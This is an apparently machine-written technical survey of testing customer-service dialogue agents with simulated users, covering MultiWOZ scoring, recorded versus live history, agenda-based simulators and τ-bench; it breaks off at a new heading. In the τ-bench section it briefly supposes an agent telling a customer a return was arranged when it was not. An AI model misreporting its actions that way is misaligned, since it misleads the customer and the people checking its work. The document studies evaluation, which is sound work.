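# Adversarial user simulation for testing dialogue agents: fixed scripts and live interaction

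## Dialogue agents, user goals and three ways to test them

A task-oriented dialogue agent is a computer program that completes a defined task for someone through conversation, such as booking a table, changing a flight or arranging the return of a parcel. Developers can test such an agent by running it on recorded conversations, by asking people to talk to it, or by having it talk to a simulated user. The simulated user is a second program, now usually a large language model, that plays the customer and replies to what the agent says. In adversarial user simulation, the tester makes the simulated user hard to serve.

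Task-oriented agents are easier to score than chatbots made for company or open-ended talk, because a booking is either right or wrong, at least in principle, while nobody can say exactly what a correct chat would look like. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) describes task-oriented agents as having a clear task, a restricted subject area and a preference for short conversations, whereas a social chatbot does better the longer people want to keep talking.

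### What the agent keeps track of

Most of the vocabulary comes from older systems made of separate modules. In the message "I need a table for six on Sunday", the *domain*, or subject area, is restaurants, and the *intent*, or what the user is trying to do, is to make a booking. The details that a booking needs are *slots*, and this message fills two of them, people = 6 and day = Sunday. Researchers also write each message as a *dialogue act*, a type of action with its arguments. The user's message becomes inform(people = 6, day = Sunday), and the agent's reply, "What time?", becomes request(time).

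The *dialogue state* is the agent's running record of what the user wants and has said so far. Older telephone systems stored it as a set of probabilities because speech recognition was unreliable. Deriu and colleagues describe a system that twice recognizes a request for Italian food, each time with low confidence. The module that tracks the state combines the two results and gives the request a fairly high probability. A dialogue manager then picks the next act (ask for a missing slot, search the database, confirm a detail), and a last module puts the act into words.

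In current agents, a single language model does most of this. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an online shop and an airline. It gives the model a written policy and tools, which are functions that read or change a database. The agent can see the database only through these tools. At each step, the model either writes to the customer or calls a tool.

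Tools that only read data are fairly harmless, since a wrong search wastes little more than time, but tools that write change a customer's order. For example, the shop's policy allows one exchange per order, and one of the agents that Yao and colleagues tested exchanged a customer's first item before dealing with the second. It could then no longer exchange the second item. Because of mistakes like this, it is worth asking whether an agent notices a problem early enough to fix it.

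### A table for six and a train

The example throughout is an invented customer who is visiting Cambridge, wants to take five friends to dinner on Sunday, and has to be in London on Monday. Her *user goal* is a description of what she wants and the facts she must tell the agent. The agent never sees this description and has to find out what she wants by talking to her. Its form follows the task descriptions given to the people who played tourists in *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018), a collection of about 10,000 written conversations.

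| | User goal | Correct final database state |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | Italian food, moderate price, city centre; a table for six on Sunday at 18:30 | One new booking at the only restaurant that fits: six people, Sunday, 18:30 |
| Train | Cambridge to London on Monday, one ticket, first departure after 09:00 | One new booking on the 09:15 train: Monday, one ticket |
| Information wanted | A reference number for each booking | No change; the agent must tell her both numbers |
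| All other records | Nothing | No change |

A *final-state check* compares the database at the end of the conversation with the right-hand column. The agent may ask its questions in any order and search any number of times, as long as the two bookings are correct and nothing else has changed. The reference numbers need a separate check on the agent's messages, which Yao and colleagues also include in their benchmark.

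All this depends on the goal having exactly one correct outcome. Without "at 18:30", a simulated user might accept seven o'clock in one run and eight in the next, and the check would then fail an agent that had done nothing wrong. To prevent this, Yao and colleagues wrote an instruction, ran an agent on it, read the conversation and revised the instruction by hand until they saw no ambiguity left. They also admit that an agent can pass the database check despite breaking the shop's policy, for example by returning an item without first asking the customer to confirm.

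### Recordings, people and simulated users

A *fixed dialogue dataset* is a set of recorded conversations in which the user's turns stay the same whatever the agent says. One example, MultiWOZ, took 1,249 paid workers to collect, but reusing it costs little more than the computing time, and every *agent under test* gets the same user turns. However, a fixed dataset shows little of how the agent behaves. Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, reviewed 20 papers on open-domain chat systems. In 16 of them, people rated replies that a system had added to the end of a conversation it had not taken part in. These raters see only one turn by the system, so they can hardly judge whether it stays coherent across turns. In only two of the papers did people talk to the system themselves, which takes more time and effort.

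Human testers do see the whole conversation. Researchers have brought them into laboratories, recruited them online and, in Pittsburgh, redirected evening callers from a bus information line to the systems being tested. But human testers are expensive, and their behaviour varies. Deriu and colleagues report that even people with written instructions forget parts of the task and then misjudge whether the system completed it. Testing also takes time. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) allowed each participant 35 to 40 minutes for four shopping tasks.

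People can report how the service looked from the customer's side, which a database does not record. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and then asked them whether the agent had succeeded. The participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check to be successes, and 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. Some of that 33% may be customers whom the agent rightly turned away, since the benchmark gives a correct refusal the same pass mark as a completed request. Faulty tasks in this version of the benchmark may also have shifted the exact figures. Even so, the disagreement is too large to treat the final-state check as a measure of customer satisfaction.

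A simulated user responds to the agent and costs far less than a person. Yao and colleagues paid 38 cents for the agent and 23 cents for the simulated user per shopping task, at 2024 prices. At that price, a tester can afford many *rollouts* of the same task. A rollout is one complete simulated conversation, including its tool calls and the final state of the database. Yao and colleagues ran each of their 115 shopping tasks at least 40 times with one model, partly to find badly written tasks. At the pace Seshadri and colleagues planned for, people would have needed roughly 700 hours to do the same.

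Each repeat of a rollout keeps the same goal and starting database, but the language model phrases things differently, so repeated rollouts help show whether an agent succeeds reliably or by luck. Changing the model that plays the user matters more. With the agent held fixed, Seshadri and colleagues measured a success rate of 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The rates varied by about three points between runs, so the gap is probably more than noise. A score therefore depends on both the agent and the simulated user, and a report that names only the agent is incomplete. Zhou and colleagues propose using simulated users for broad, repeatable comparisons, then having people carry out a smaller set of the same tasks before anyone makes claims about real customers.

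### Who counts as adversarial

Researchers use the word "adversarial" for at least three sorts of user, and what counts as a good result differs between them.

Some users are merely difficult. The woman in Cambridge might type "table 6 sun", lose her temper when a booking fails, and ask for a window seat that the train tool cannot reserve. She still wants her two bookings and is entitled to them, so the correct final state is still the one in the table above. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) simulate users like her in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*. These users behave badly in various ways but eventually tell the agent everything it needs, so missing information cannot explain an agent's failure.

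A *rule-breaking user* wants something that the agent's policy forbids. Suppose the same woman has a non-refundable ticket and invents a family emergency to get her money back. The correct final state contains no refund, so an agent that grants one fails. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) examines customers who try to exploit an agent for personal benefit in settings with rules on refunds and cancellations.

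Attackers want harmful output from the underlying language model, rather than help with a restaurant or a train. They usually try a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model drop its safeguards. Dishonest customers can try jailbreaks too, so the boundary between attacks and rule-breaking is not perfectly sharp. But Nakash and colleagues found that persuasion planned around the company's policy worked better on customer-service agents than conventional jailbreak methods, which is a fair reason to treat rule-breaking and attacks separately.

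From here on, an *adversarial user* is a simulated user designed to be hard to serve, with a legitimate goal unless the text says otherwise. This report occasionally discusses rule-breaking users, but it doesn't cover attackers seeking harmful output, who are a separate subject with a large literature.

### From word pairs to language models

Simulated users predate the language models that now play them. Through the 1990s, a team would typically design a few dialogue strategies by hand, build a system around them and try it on real users, which was slow and needed many participants. According to Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006), in *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques for reinforcement-learning of dialogue management*, researchers turned to simulation because they wanted systems to learn a strategy by trial and error, and no collection of recordings was large enough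 for that. A recording also cannot show how the user would have answered a question the system never asked. Researchers therefore used early simulated users mostly to train systems, and only secondarily to test them.

Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed the first statistical user simulator in 1997. Their *bigram* model, named for the pairs of acts it uses, estimates P(user act | last system act), the probability of each possible reply given only what the system has just said. It works in any domain but ignores earlier turns, so the simulated user may give New York as both its departure city and its destination. Its conversations tended to be long, with the user repeating itself or changing its earlier answers.

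Over the next few years, most of the work aimed to give the simulated user a goal. Levin and colleagues allowed only sensible replies to each question, with one probability for answering it and others for volunteering something else. These probabilities set how cooperative the user was, but each reply still depended only on the last question. Scheffler and Young added a goal that stayed the same throughout the conversation, but someone had to map out every possible conversation path in advance. Pietquin avoided the need for this map by making each probability depend on the user's goal and memory, and set the probabilities by hand.

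In 2007, Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues introduced the version that lasted, in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*. Their *agenda-based* user has an explicit goal and a stack of things still to say, which it reorders as the system responds. They trained a tourist-information system on tens of thousands of simulated conversations and then tested it with 40 people. It recommended a correct venue in 145 of 160 conversations (90.6%), although the speech recogniser got nearly a third of the words wrong. This is good evidence that training with a simulated user can prepare a system for people, in a small domain where every task has a solution. It is much weaker evidence about whether such a user would expose a system's faults.

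The MeMo workbench, which Engelbrecht and colleagues introduced in 2009 to catch usability problems early in development, is a closer precursor of today's difficult simulated users. Designers could give its simulated users traits such as anxiety, little knowledge of the domain or poor hearing. Hand-written rules for each trait changed the probability of particular actions. Deriu and colleagues report mixed results from a comparison with older and younger people using a smart-home system. The simulation correctly predicted which group would rate the system higher and which version of its help function older people would like less. It did not always reproduce the absolute figures, and it was poor at predicting a person's next action.

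Neural networks then replaced some of the hand-written rules. Asri and colleagues (2016), in *A Sequence-to-Sequence Model for User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trained a network that reads the entire conversation so far and produces the user's next acts without a stack. Such networks needed a lot of labelled conversation for training. Language models largely removed that need. Terragni and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning User Simulators for Task-Oriented Dialog Systems*, gave a language model a goal, some example dialogues and the conversation so far, and had it write the user's next message.

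The wording became much more natural, but an old weakness came back. In *Reliable LLM-based User Simulator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, Sekulić, Terragni and colleagues (2024) report that users simulated by prompting alone invent facts, repeat themselves and leave parts of their goal unmentioned. One response has been to train models specifically to play the user. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flipping the Dialogue* because most earlier work had only told an assistant model to pretend to be a user. Another response is to bring back the agenda, as the "agenda-driven" framework *ARGUS* (2026) does.

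These simulated users had better language but were no harder to deal with. Shim and colleagues reviewed the simulators used for tool-calling agents and found only the *cooperative user*, which states its needs clearly, answers the agent's questions and stays patient.

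## How a fixed dialogue dataset scores an agent, and what it cannot test

The people whose conversations fill the fixed datasets were cooperative too, mainly because researchers paid them to be. MultiWOZ is one of the most widely used of these datasets, and the way it was collected largely explains which customers it leaves out.

### Collecting MultiWOZ

MultiWOZ is short for Multi-Domain Wizard-of-Oz. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person plays the computer, which lets researchers record natural conversations before they have a working system. Budzianowski and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Some workers played tourists, and others played the clerk at a Cambridge information centre.

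A program wrote each tourist's goal by filling a template with randomly chosen requirements. In one sample, the tourist wants a four-star hotel with free wifi for three people and five nights, then a table at a restaurant in the same area that serves Australasian food, or British food if there is no such place. The workers playing tourists saw these instructions a few at a time to make them easier to take in. The clerk typed each requirement into a web form that searched a database, and wrote a reply from the results. The form's contents after each message are the dialogue state, so the clerks annotated the conversations as they worked, which saved a great deal of labelling.

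The collection contains 10,438 conversations with 115,434 turns in total. It covers seven domains (restaurants, hotels, attractions, trains, taxis, the hospital and the police), and 7,032 of the conversations involve more than one. Budzianowski and colleagues set aside 1,000 conversations for testing and about as many for tuning. To keep comparisons between models fair, they limited both sets to fully successful conversations with a human clerk.

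### Turning a conversation into a score

*Joint goal accuracy* measures whether an agent keeps track of what the user wants. Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, count a turn as correct only if every value in the agent's dialogue state matches the label. Suppose the visitor to Cambridge asks for a table for six on Sunday, and the agent notes six people on Saturday. It has one of the two slots right but scores zero for the turn. Under this harsh rule, a state tracker called TRADE got only 48.6% of turns right, although it got 96.9% of individual slots right.

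Two other measures, *Inform* and *Success*, apply to whole conversations. A conversation passes Inform if the last restaurant, hotel or train the agent offered in each domain fits the user's requirements. It passes Success if the agent also gave all the information the user asked for, such as a postcode or a phone number. Nekvinda and Dušek (2021), in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, explain that testers compute both on *delexicalised* text, in which placeholders stand in for names and numbers. An agent therefore gets credit for writing the placeholder for a phone number, even if it would have filled in the wrong number.

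*BLEU* comes from machine translation. It measures how many short word sequences in the agent's reply also occur in the clerk's reply at the same point. Many researchers then add everything up:

Combined score = BLEU + (Inform + Success) / 2

For example, *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports 94.3% Inform, 85.4% Success and a BLEU of 19.47 for the MTTOD system. Its combined score is 19.47 + (94.3 + 85.4) / 2 = 109.32.

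One point of BLEU thus counts as much as two points of Success, which is hard to defend. If the clerk wrote "What time?" and the agent writes "When would you like to eat?", both are asking for the same information, but the two questions have no words in common. Cheng and colleagues found that 4,686 of MTTOD's 7,372 replies had a BLEU below 1 out of 100. Some of these low scores come from how BLEU behaves on short sentences, but they are still a poor reason to rank one agent above another.

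As Nekvinda and Dušek define them, neither Inform nor Success covers the day, time or party size of a restaurant booking. An agent that books the visitor's table for the wrong day could still get full marks for the restaurant, although its joint goal accuracy would normally suffer. High scores can also be misleading. The human clerks' replies score 93.7% on Inform and 90.9% on Success, while a system called LAVA scores 95.9% and 93.5%, partly because the test gives it the correct dialogue state. LAVA's replies are far less varied, with 708 different three-word sequences compared with 25,212 in the clerks'. Few customers would prefer LAVA to the clerks, so small differences near the top of these measures probably mean little.

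### Whose replies go into the history

To run the test, a program shows the agent a recorded conversation up to one of the user's messages, collects the agent's reply, and moves on to the next user message. The tester has to choose what the agent then sees as its own previous turn.

With *recorded history*, the program scores the agent's reply and then replaces it with the clerk's. Nekvinda and Dušek describe scores of this kind, in which the agent always continues a conversation that the clerk has conducted. With *own history*, the program keeps what the agent wrote. *UBAR* (2020) presents a system that works this way, reading the user's messages together with everything it has generated, which is closer to real use. In both cases, the user's messages come from the recording.

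Suppose there is a recording of the Cambridge visitor. She asks for a moderately priced Italian restaurant in the centre. The clerk names the only one and asks when she wants to eat, and she replies "Sunday at 18:30". The clerk asks how many people are coming, books a table for six and gives her a reference number. She thanks him and asks about trains to London.

The agent under test might reasonably ask for the party size first. It might also mistakenly book the table for Saturday.

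| | Recorded history | Own history | Live user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks how many people are coming, where the clerk asked for a time | The program swaps in the clerk's question, and "Sunday at 18:30" answers it | "Sunday at 18:30" follows the agent's question without answering it | The user can say "six" |
| The agent books Saturday instead of Sunday | The program swaps in the clerk's correct booking | The mistake stays, and the recorded thanks follow it | The user can object, and the agent has to change the booking |

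Cheng and colleagues call the underlying fault *policy mismatch*. The recorded user was replying to the original speaker, not to the agent under test. In one of their examples, a user wants Indian food and the recorded clerk asks about price. The agent asks which part of town instead, but the recorded user still answers that expensive would be great. In another, the agent asks where a taxi should pick the user up, and the recorded user gives an arrival time.

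Using the recorded history keeps the agent from seeing the mismatch but creates a different problem. In the example, the clerk named the restaurant in the same message in which he asked for a time. If the agent waits a turn to give the name, the program replaces the agent's message with the clerk's. The history now shows the restaurant as already named, so the agent has little reason to name it again, and Inform counts the conversation as a failure. Nekvinda and Dušek note that, in practice, an agent has to offer the restaurant at the same turn as in the recording.

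Cheng and colleagues also measured the coherence of the conversations. They trained a classifier to tell consecutive messages in MultiWOZ from randomly paired ones, then used its average confidence as a coherence score out of 100. Three agents scored between 82.7 and 83.7 when their replies were placed among the recorded user turns, and between 95.9 and 97.1 with a simulated user. The original human conversations scored 93.1. The simulated conversations were probably not more coherent than the human ones, so the classifier seems to give higher scores to predictable text. The size of the gap between recorded and simulated users is therefore uncertain, but the conversations with recorded users also scored about 10 points below the human originals.

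*Error recovery* means noticing that a conversation or an action has gone wrong, repairing it, and still completing the task. With recorded history, the agent has no mistake to notice, because the program removes it before the agent's next turn. With own history, the Saturday booking remains in the conversation, and a careful agent might spot the mistake unprompted. But in her next message the visitor thanks the agent for a booking she never wanted, and if the agent apologises and offers to change the day, her following message is still about trains. Because her messages are recorded, she cannot point out the agent's mistake or show whether the repair satisfied her.

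### Why the recorded tourists seldom complain

*Where is the context?* (2020), a critique of dialogue datasets, points out that the MultiWOZ workers were instructed to want a particular thing. Unlike someone making their own dinner plans, a worker lost nothing if the restaurant was full. The requirements were on the screen, so there was little to be confused about. And a worker who wanted to finish a paid job had no reason to withhold a detail the clerk needed.

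The set-up also gave workers little chance to get fed up, because several of them could contribute to a single conversation, each reading the earlier messages before adding one. Budzianowski and colleagues then cleaned the data by correcting or deleting very short messages and conversations. The workers who labelled the dialogue acts could also report confusing messages and tourists who had strayed from the task. These checks are sensible for producing clean training data, but one-word answers from a worker playing a sulky customer might well have been treated as errors.

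Budzianowski and colleagues sometimes gave users the goal of finding a restaurant or hotel that did not exist, to encourage them to change their minds. But the instructions also told users what to ask for instead, so the change of plan was scripted too.

*EmoWOZ* (Feng, Lubis and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to counting complaints in MultiWOZ. Three workers labeled the emotion in each of the dataset's roughly 71,500 user messages. Users expressed dissatisfaction with the clerk in only 914 messages (1.3%), were abusive in 44, and apologized in 838. They expressed satisfaction in 17,061 (23.8%), and most of the remaining messages were neutral.

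Feng and colleagues also collected 996 conversations in which people used a machine to find information about the same subjects, and 34.8% of the user messages expressed dissatisfaction. The users wrote about half as many words per message as the MultiWOZ tourists, and their conversations averaged 24 turns instead of 14. Part of the difference comes from the machine's poor performance. It started from a version that completed 55% of tasks with a simulated user, and by the end people rated 73% of its conversations successful. A better agent would annoy people less, but the comparison shows that polite messages to a human clerk are a poor guide to the messages a struggling agent will receive.

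Users of the machine tended to show this dissatisfaction by repeating or correcting themselves rather than by shouting, so the label covers many ordinary corrections, though Feng and colleagues did not count these separately. *A Unified Approach to Emotion Detection and Task-Oriented Dialogue Modeling* (2024) reprints an exchange from the combined collection in which a user asks for a taxi and the system asks about a hotel reservation. The user points out that they are talking about a taxi, the system recommends an art gallery, and the user replies with only the word "Taxi."

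Even the 914 complaints in MultiWOZ are of limited use for testing recovery, because they are about what the clerk did. An agent will still get the complaint if it handles the same moment well, and will get none about a different mistake of its own.

### What changes when the user can react

Takanobu and colleagues compared scores on fixed data with results from live conversations. They assembled 16 complete systems from published parts and tested each on the same 1,000 user goals in conversations with an agenda-based simulated user. A conversation succeeded if the system met every requirement and supplied all requested information within 20 turns.

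Four of the systems differed only in their state tracker:

| State tracker | Joint goal accuracy on fixed data | Tasks completed with the live simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| COMER | 48.8% | 17.3% |
| TRADE | 48.6% | 22.4% |
| SUMBT | 46.7% | 27.8% |
| MDBT | 15.6% | 18.8% |

COMER was the most accurate tracker on the recorded dialogues but performed worst in live conversation, where it ranked below a tracker with a third of its accuracy on the recordings. The ranking also reversed for language generation. A neural generator scored 51.6 BLEU, against 33.1 for a module that retrieved sentences from the dataset. In otherwise identical systems, however, the one with the neural generator completed 43.0% of tasks, while the one with the retrieval module completed 80.9%.

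Policy mismatch is only part of the explanation. Takanobu and colleagues suspect that labelling errors distorted the tracker scores. They also found that these trackers record the user's requirements but drop the intent, so the next module had no record, for instance, that the user wanted to confirm a booking time. The live test showed that parts that each looked fine alone worked badly together. It also showed how early mistakes caused later ones. In one conversation, the system with SUMBT missed a price range early on. The simulated user then asked repeatedly for a postcode without getting it, and the task failed. With recorded history, the user would have moved on after one turn.

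One hundred people then tried five of the systems. The system that did best with the simulated user also did best with people, but people completed 62% of tasks with it, compared with 80.9% for the simulated user. With another system, people completed 14% and the simulated user 40.4%. A live test with a cooperative simulated user can therefore greatly overstate how well a system works with people.

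Cheng and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison that changed only the user and kept the agents, tasks and measures the same. Their simulated user was a small language model trained on the tourists' side of the MultiWOZ dialogues.

| Agent | Inform, recorded user | Inform, live user | Success, recorded user | Success, live user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBAR | 91.9% | 95.1% | 82.8% | 92.0% |
| PPTOD | 92.0% | 91.5% | 79.9% | 86.2% |
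| MTTOD | 94.3% | 94.0% | 85.4% | 91.0% |

Success rose for all three agents when a live user replaced the recorded ones, while Inform barely changed for two of them. MTTOD scored highest with recorded users and UBAR with the live user, though the margins are small. The recorded users had apparently lowered the agents' scores because they could not answer a good question when an agent asked one.

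Cheng and colleagues then trained MTTOD and the simulated user together, rewarding both whenever a conversation succeeded. Averaged over five training runs, Inform reached 98.0% and Success 97.1%. These scores explain the question in the paper's title, but they mostly show that two programs can learn to suit each other. The agent's language got worse during this training. In one reply, it wrote that a restaurant called Cote "is cb21uf", which is the postcode. The reply contains the name and postcode that the measures reward, but a real customer would have to guess what it means. Testing against a live simulated user can therefore be easier than testing on recordings if that user states every requirement and never loses patience.

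A cooperative user can still cause trouble by not giving all the information at once. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 complete instructions from existing tests of programming, database queries, tool calls, arithmetic and writing, and split each into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn, starting with the general request. They ran 15 language models ten times on each instruction, for more than 200,000 conversations.

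On average, the models scored 39% lower when the information came in pieces than when it came in one message, mainly because they became less reliable. For each instruction, Laban and Hayashi compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its bad runs (the 10th percentile). The good runs got 16% worse, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. In a smaller experiment with two of the models, splitting an instruction into just two pieces was enough to cause the problem. All 15 models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the size of the drop may not hold for current ones.

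The models tended to guess at missing details, give a full answer too early, and keep relying on it even when new information contradicted it. Laban and Hayashi tried having the user repeat everything in a final message. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's average from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it scored when it had the whole instruction from the start. The final message gave the model all the facts again, so its score probably stayed lower because of its own earlier attempts, which a test with recorded history deletes.

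Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBench*, found that a live user can also help. In each of their 1,590 tasks, the agent watches a short first-person video and uses tools to search and change a database. One task says that if a certain wine in the video costs more than $100, the agent should add the cheapest sweet wine of the same origin to the cart. Liu and colleagues ran eight models in three modes. In the static mode, the user gives the entire request in one message and then says nothing more, so the agent is not given a recorded conversation. In the easy dynamic mode, an ordinary simulated user talks the agent through the task. In the hard dynamic mode, the user may be impatient, bring up irrelevant matters, or end the conversation if the agent's replies are too long.

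Seven of the eight models did worse with the hard user than with the easy one, and the eighth did better by less than a point. Five models did better with the easy user than in the static mode. Qwen3.6-Plus, for example, completed 8.3% of tasks in the static mode, 24.8% with the easy user and 17.2% with the hard one. Gemini-3.1-Pro, the strongest model, did best in the static mode, completing 41.6% of tasks there, 36.2% with the easy user and 27.0% with the hard one.

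Liu and colleagues concluded from the conversations that the easy user was doing part of the agent's work. It gave one requirement at a time, so the agent didn't have to plan the whole job. It also corrected mistakes, for example when the agent offered a bitter wine after a request for a sweet one. Some of the failures in static mode also came from the rules of the test, since an agent failed the task if it asked a question.

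This only appears to contradict Laban and Hayashi, because the two simulated users behave differently. Laban and Hayashi's user reveals a single problem in fragments, which the agent must combine before it can solve the problem correctly. EgoBench's user tends to give one manageable step at a time and points out errors. Laban and Hayashi also warn that testing models on conversations made of separate subtasks overestimates how well they handle multiple turns. The difficulty of a live test therefore depends on what the user reveals, when they reveal it, and whether they correct the agent.

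### What fixed data is still good for

A fixed dataset is easy to rerun after every change to an agent, and its user turns never vary. The scores are comparable only if everyone computes them in the same way, which MultiWOZ researchers have not always done. When Nekvinda and Dušek scored the outputs of 13 systems with one program, the Inform rate of the DAMD system fell from a reported 76.3% to 57.9%, and UBAR's from 95.7% to 83.4%. They also found that 174 of the 1,000 test goals already appear in the training or tuning data, and that the test conversations contain no new slot values. A system could in theory do well by memorising the database, even if everyone used the same scoring program.

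Fixed data is most useful for finding which part of an agent is failing. Budzianowski and colleagues gave a reply generator the correct dialogue state at every turn, so tracking errors could not explain why it scored only 71.3% Inform and 61.0% Success. Nekvinda and Dušek rescored DAMD under more lenient rules that partly hide tracking errors. Its Inform rate rose from 57.9% to 73.7%, so they could attribute much of its low score to the tracker. When a live conversation fails, someone usually has to read through it to find where it went wrong.

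Recordings can even test one part of recovery, noticing that the user is unhappy. Feng and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise emotions in user messages and scored them with F1, a measure out of 100 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. For dissatisfaction, a classifier that saw only the latest message scored 35.1, and one that saw the whole conversation scored 61.7. Context helps because a complaint is often just a repeated request. This test doesn't need a live user because the classifier only has to recognise the complaint, not respond to it.

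Testers can also alter the recorded messages while keeping the correct answers. "I need a table for six on Sunday" might become "tabel for 6 sunday pls", which still means people = 6 and day = Sunday. If the agent got the state right for the original message but gets it wrong for the altered one, the change in wording caused the error. The same method works for paraphrases, missing punctuation and speech recognition errors, and it lets the tester control precisely how much noise to add.

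Laban and Hayashi used a reworded static test as a control. They put all the pieces of each split instruction into a single message as a list, and the models kept 95.1% of their original score on average. Three of the smaller models kept only 86% to 92%, so rewording does hurt weaker models. For the rest, the test almost ruled out wording as the cause of the much larger drop in conversation. However, a reworded script still can't react to the agent, so a scripted user who types "tabel" will thank the agent for the Saturday booking whatever the agent said.

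### Keeping the goals and dropping the recorded turns

MultiWOZ also includes goals and a database, which work just as well with a live user. Takanobu and colleagues kept the database and wrote 1,000 new goals with roughly the same mix of requirements as the originals. If nothing in the database matched a goal, they drew another. Cheng and colleagues used the dataset's own goals. They used the tourists' messages only to train the simulated user and as the recorded side of their comparison. Later researchers have also given MultiWOZ tasks to deliberately difficult simulated users.

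The database needs a record of which bookings are possible before it can properly support live conversations. It has none because refusals during the collection came from the clerks' instructions, which sometimes told them to turn down a booking and suggest another time or place. Nekvinda and Dušek found that some systems got around this by reading the outcome from the recording's labels, while others behaved randomly. A live conversation has no such labels, so the tester has to decide beforehand whether the Italian restaurant has a table for six at 18:30 on Sunday, and what the visitor will accept if it doesn't.

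## How a simulated user works, turn by turn

After each message from the agent, a simulated user must choose its reply. Language models now do this from a written description of the customer. The older agenda-based user followed explicit rules, which make the process easier to see.

### A goal and a stack of things to say

Schatzmann and colleagues' simulated user has a goal in two parts. *Constraints* describe what the user wants, such as a central bar that serves beer, and *requests* are facts to find out, such as the bar's phone number. Before the conversation, a program turns every constraint into an inform act and every request into a request act. It then puts these acts in a stack called the *agenda*, ordered by priority with a goodbye at the bottom.

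On its turn, the user takes one or more acts off the top and says them. When the agent replies, the program puts a new act on top for each item in the agent's message, such as an answer to a question or a correction to a wrong detail. It then deletes duplicates and any requests that the agent has already answered. If the visitor to Cambridge were a program of this kind, her agenda for the restaurant might change like this:

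| Moment | Agenda, from the top |
|---|---|
| Before she speaks | inform(food = Italian), inform(day = Sunday), inform(people = 6), inform(time = 18:30), request(reference), bye() |
| She has asked for Italian food on Sunday | inform(people = 6), inform(time = 18:30), request(reference), bye() |
| The agent has taken the day as Saturday and asked for a time | negate(day = Sunday), inform(time = 18:30), inform(people = 6), request(reference), bye() |
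| She has corrected the day | inform(time = 18:30), inform(people = 6), request(reference), bye() |

The number of acts the simulated user takes each turn is random and usually small, and it controls how much information the user volunteers. If the user takes one act at a time, the agent gets single facts, and if the user takes four, the agent gets most of the order at once.

In symbols, the user's state is S = (A, G), where A is the agenda and G is the goal. If the agent's message contains M items, the probability of the M acts that go on top is

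P(new acts | message, G) = P(act 1 | item 1, G) × … × P(act M | item M, G)

Each factor depends on only one item and the goal. That leaves few enough probabilities for a designer to set by hand, so Schatzmann and colleagues didn't need recorded conversations to build their simulated user.

The goal can also change. For example, if the agent reports that nothing matches, the program may drop the user's price requirement. Real customers change their goals this way, but a change would require a new correct answer for the final-state check, so testers usually keep the goal fixed.

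An agenda makes some mistakes almost impossible. The simulated visitor can't leave out the party size, because it stays on the stack until she states it, and she can't say goodbye until everything above the goodbye is gone. But someone has to write rules for every kind of message. If the agent explains that groups of six must pay a deposit, and nobody has written a dialogue act for deposits, she has no sensible reply.

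### A language model in place of the stack

A language model can answer the question about the deposit because it reads the agent's message directly. In *User Simulation with Large Language Models for Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Davidson, Romeo and colleagues (2023) prompted a model with a goal and two example conversations, much as Terragni and colleagues did. A program sends each of the model's messages to the agent, adds the message and the agent's reply to the history, and calls the model again with the updated history. The loop ends when the model writes an end-of-conversation marker.

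Newer models can follow written instructions instead of examples, but the loop is the same. It keeps no separate record of what the user has already said or received, so the model has to work this out from the history before every message, and it sometimes gets it wrong.

### The design of τ-bench

τ-bench, the set of shopping and airline tasks from Yao and colleagues, has become the usual starting point for tests of this kind. The shop has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the airline has 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. There are 115 shopping tasks and 50 airline tasks.

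One shopping customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. Under her hidden instruction, she is to mention both requests together. If she can have only one, she wants the one that saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. She is also described as in debt, sad and very brief. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the correct result is to return the bottle and change nothing else.

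The simulated user cannot see the agent's tool calls. If the agent tells Mei that it has arranged the return when it hasn't, she can't tell. The agent also has to follow rules that the software does not enforce. For example, a tool will reject a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but the agent has to work out a passenger's free baggage allowance from the written policy.

The conversation ends when the simulated user writes its closing marker, and the agent may take at most 30 actions before then. The score is

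r = r_action × r_output

where both factors are 0 or 1. The first is 1 only if the final database matches the correct one exactly, and the second is 1 only if the agent's messages contain the required information. In Mei's case, the program looks for the text "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that swapped the two savings would therefore pass the output check, although it might have led her to choose the wrong option.

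Yao and colleagues tested how much the agents relied on the policy by removing it from the prompt. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the shopping tasks. The shopping tasks therefore seem to test common sense more than rule-following. In a separate run of all the shopping tasks, GPT-4o failed 40, and the researchers traced four of these to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions. Of the other 36, just over half involved wrong details or information, and a quarter involved wrong decisions under the shop's rules. In the rest, the agent completed only part of the request.

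### Letting the user act

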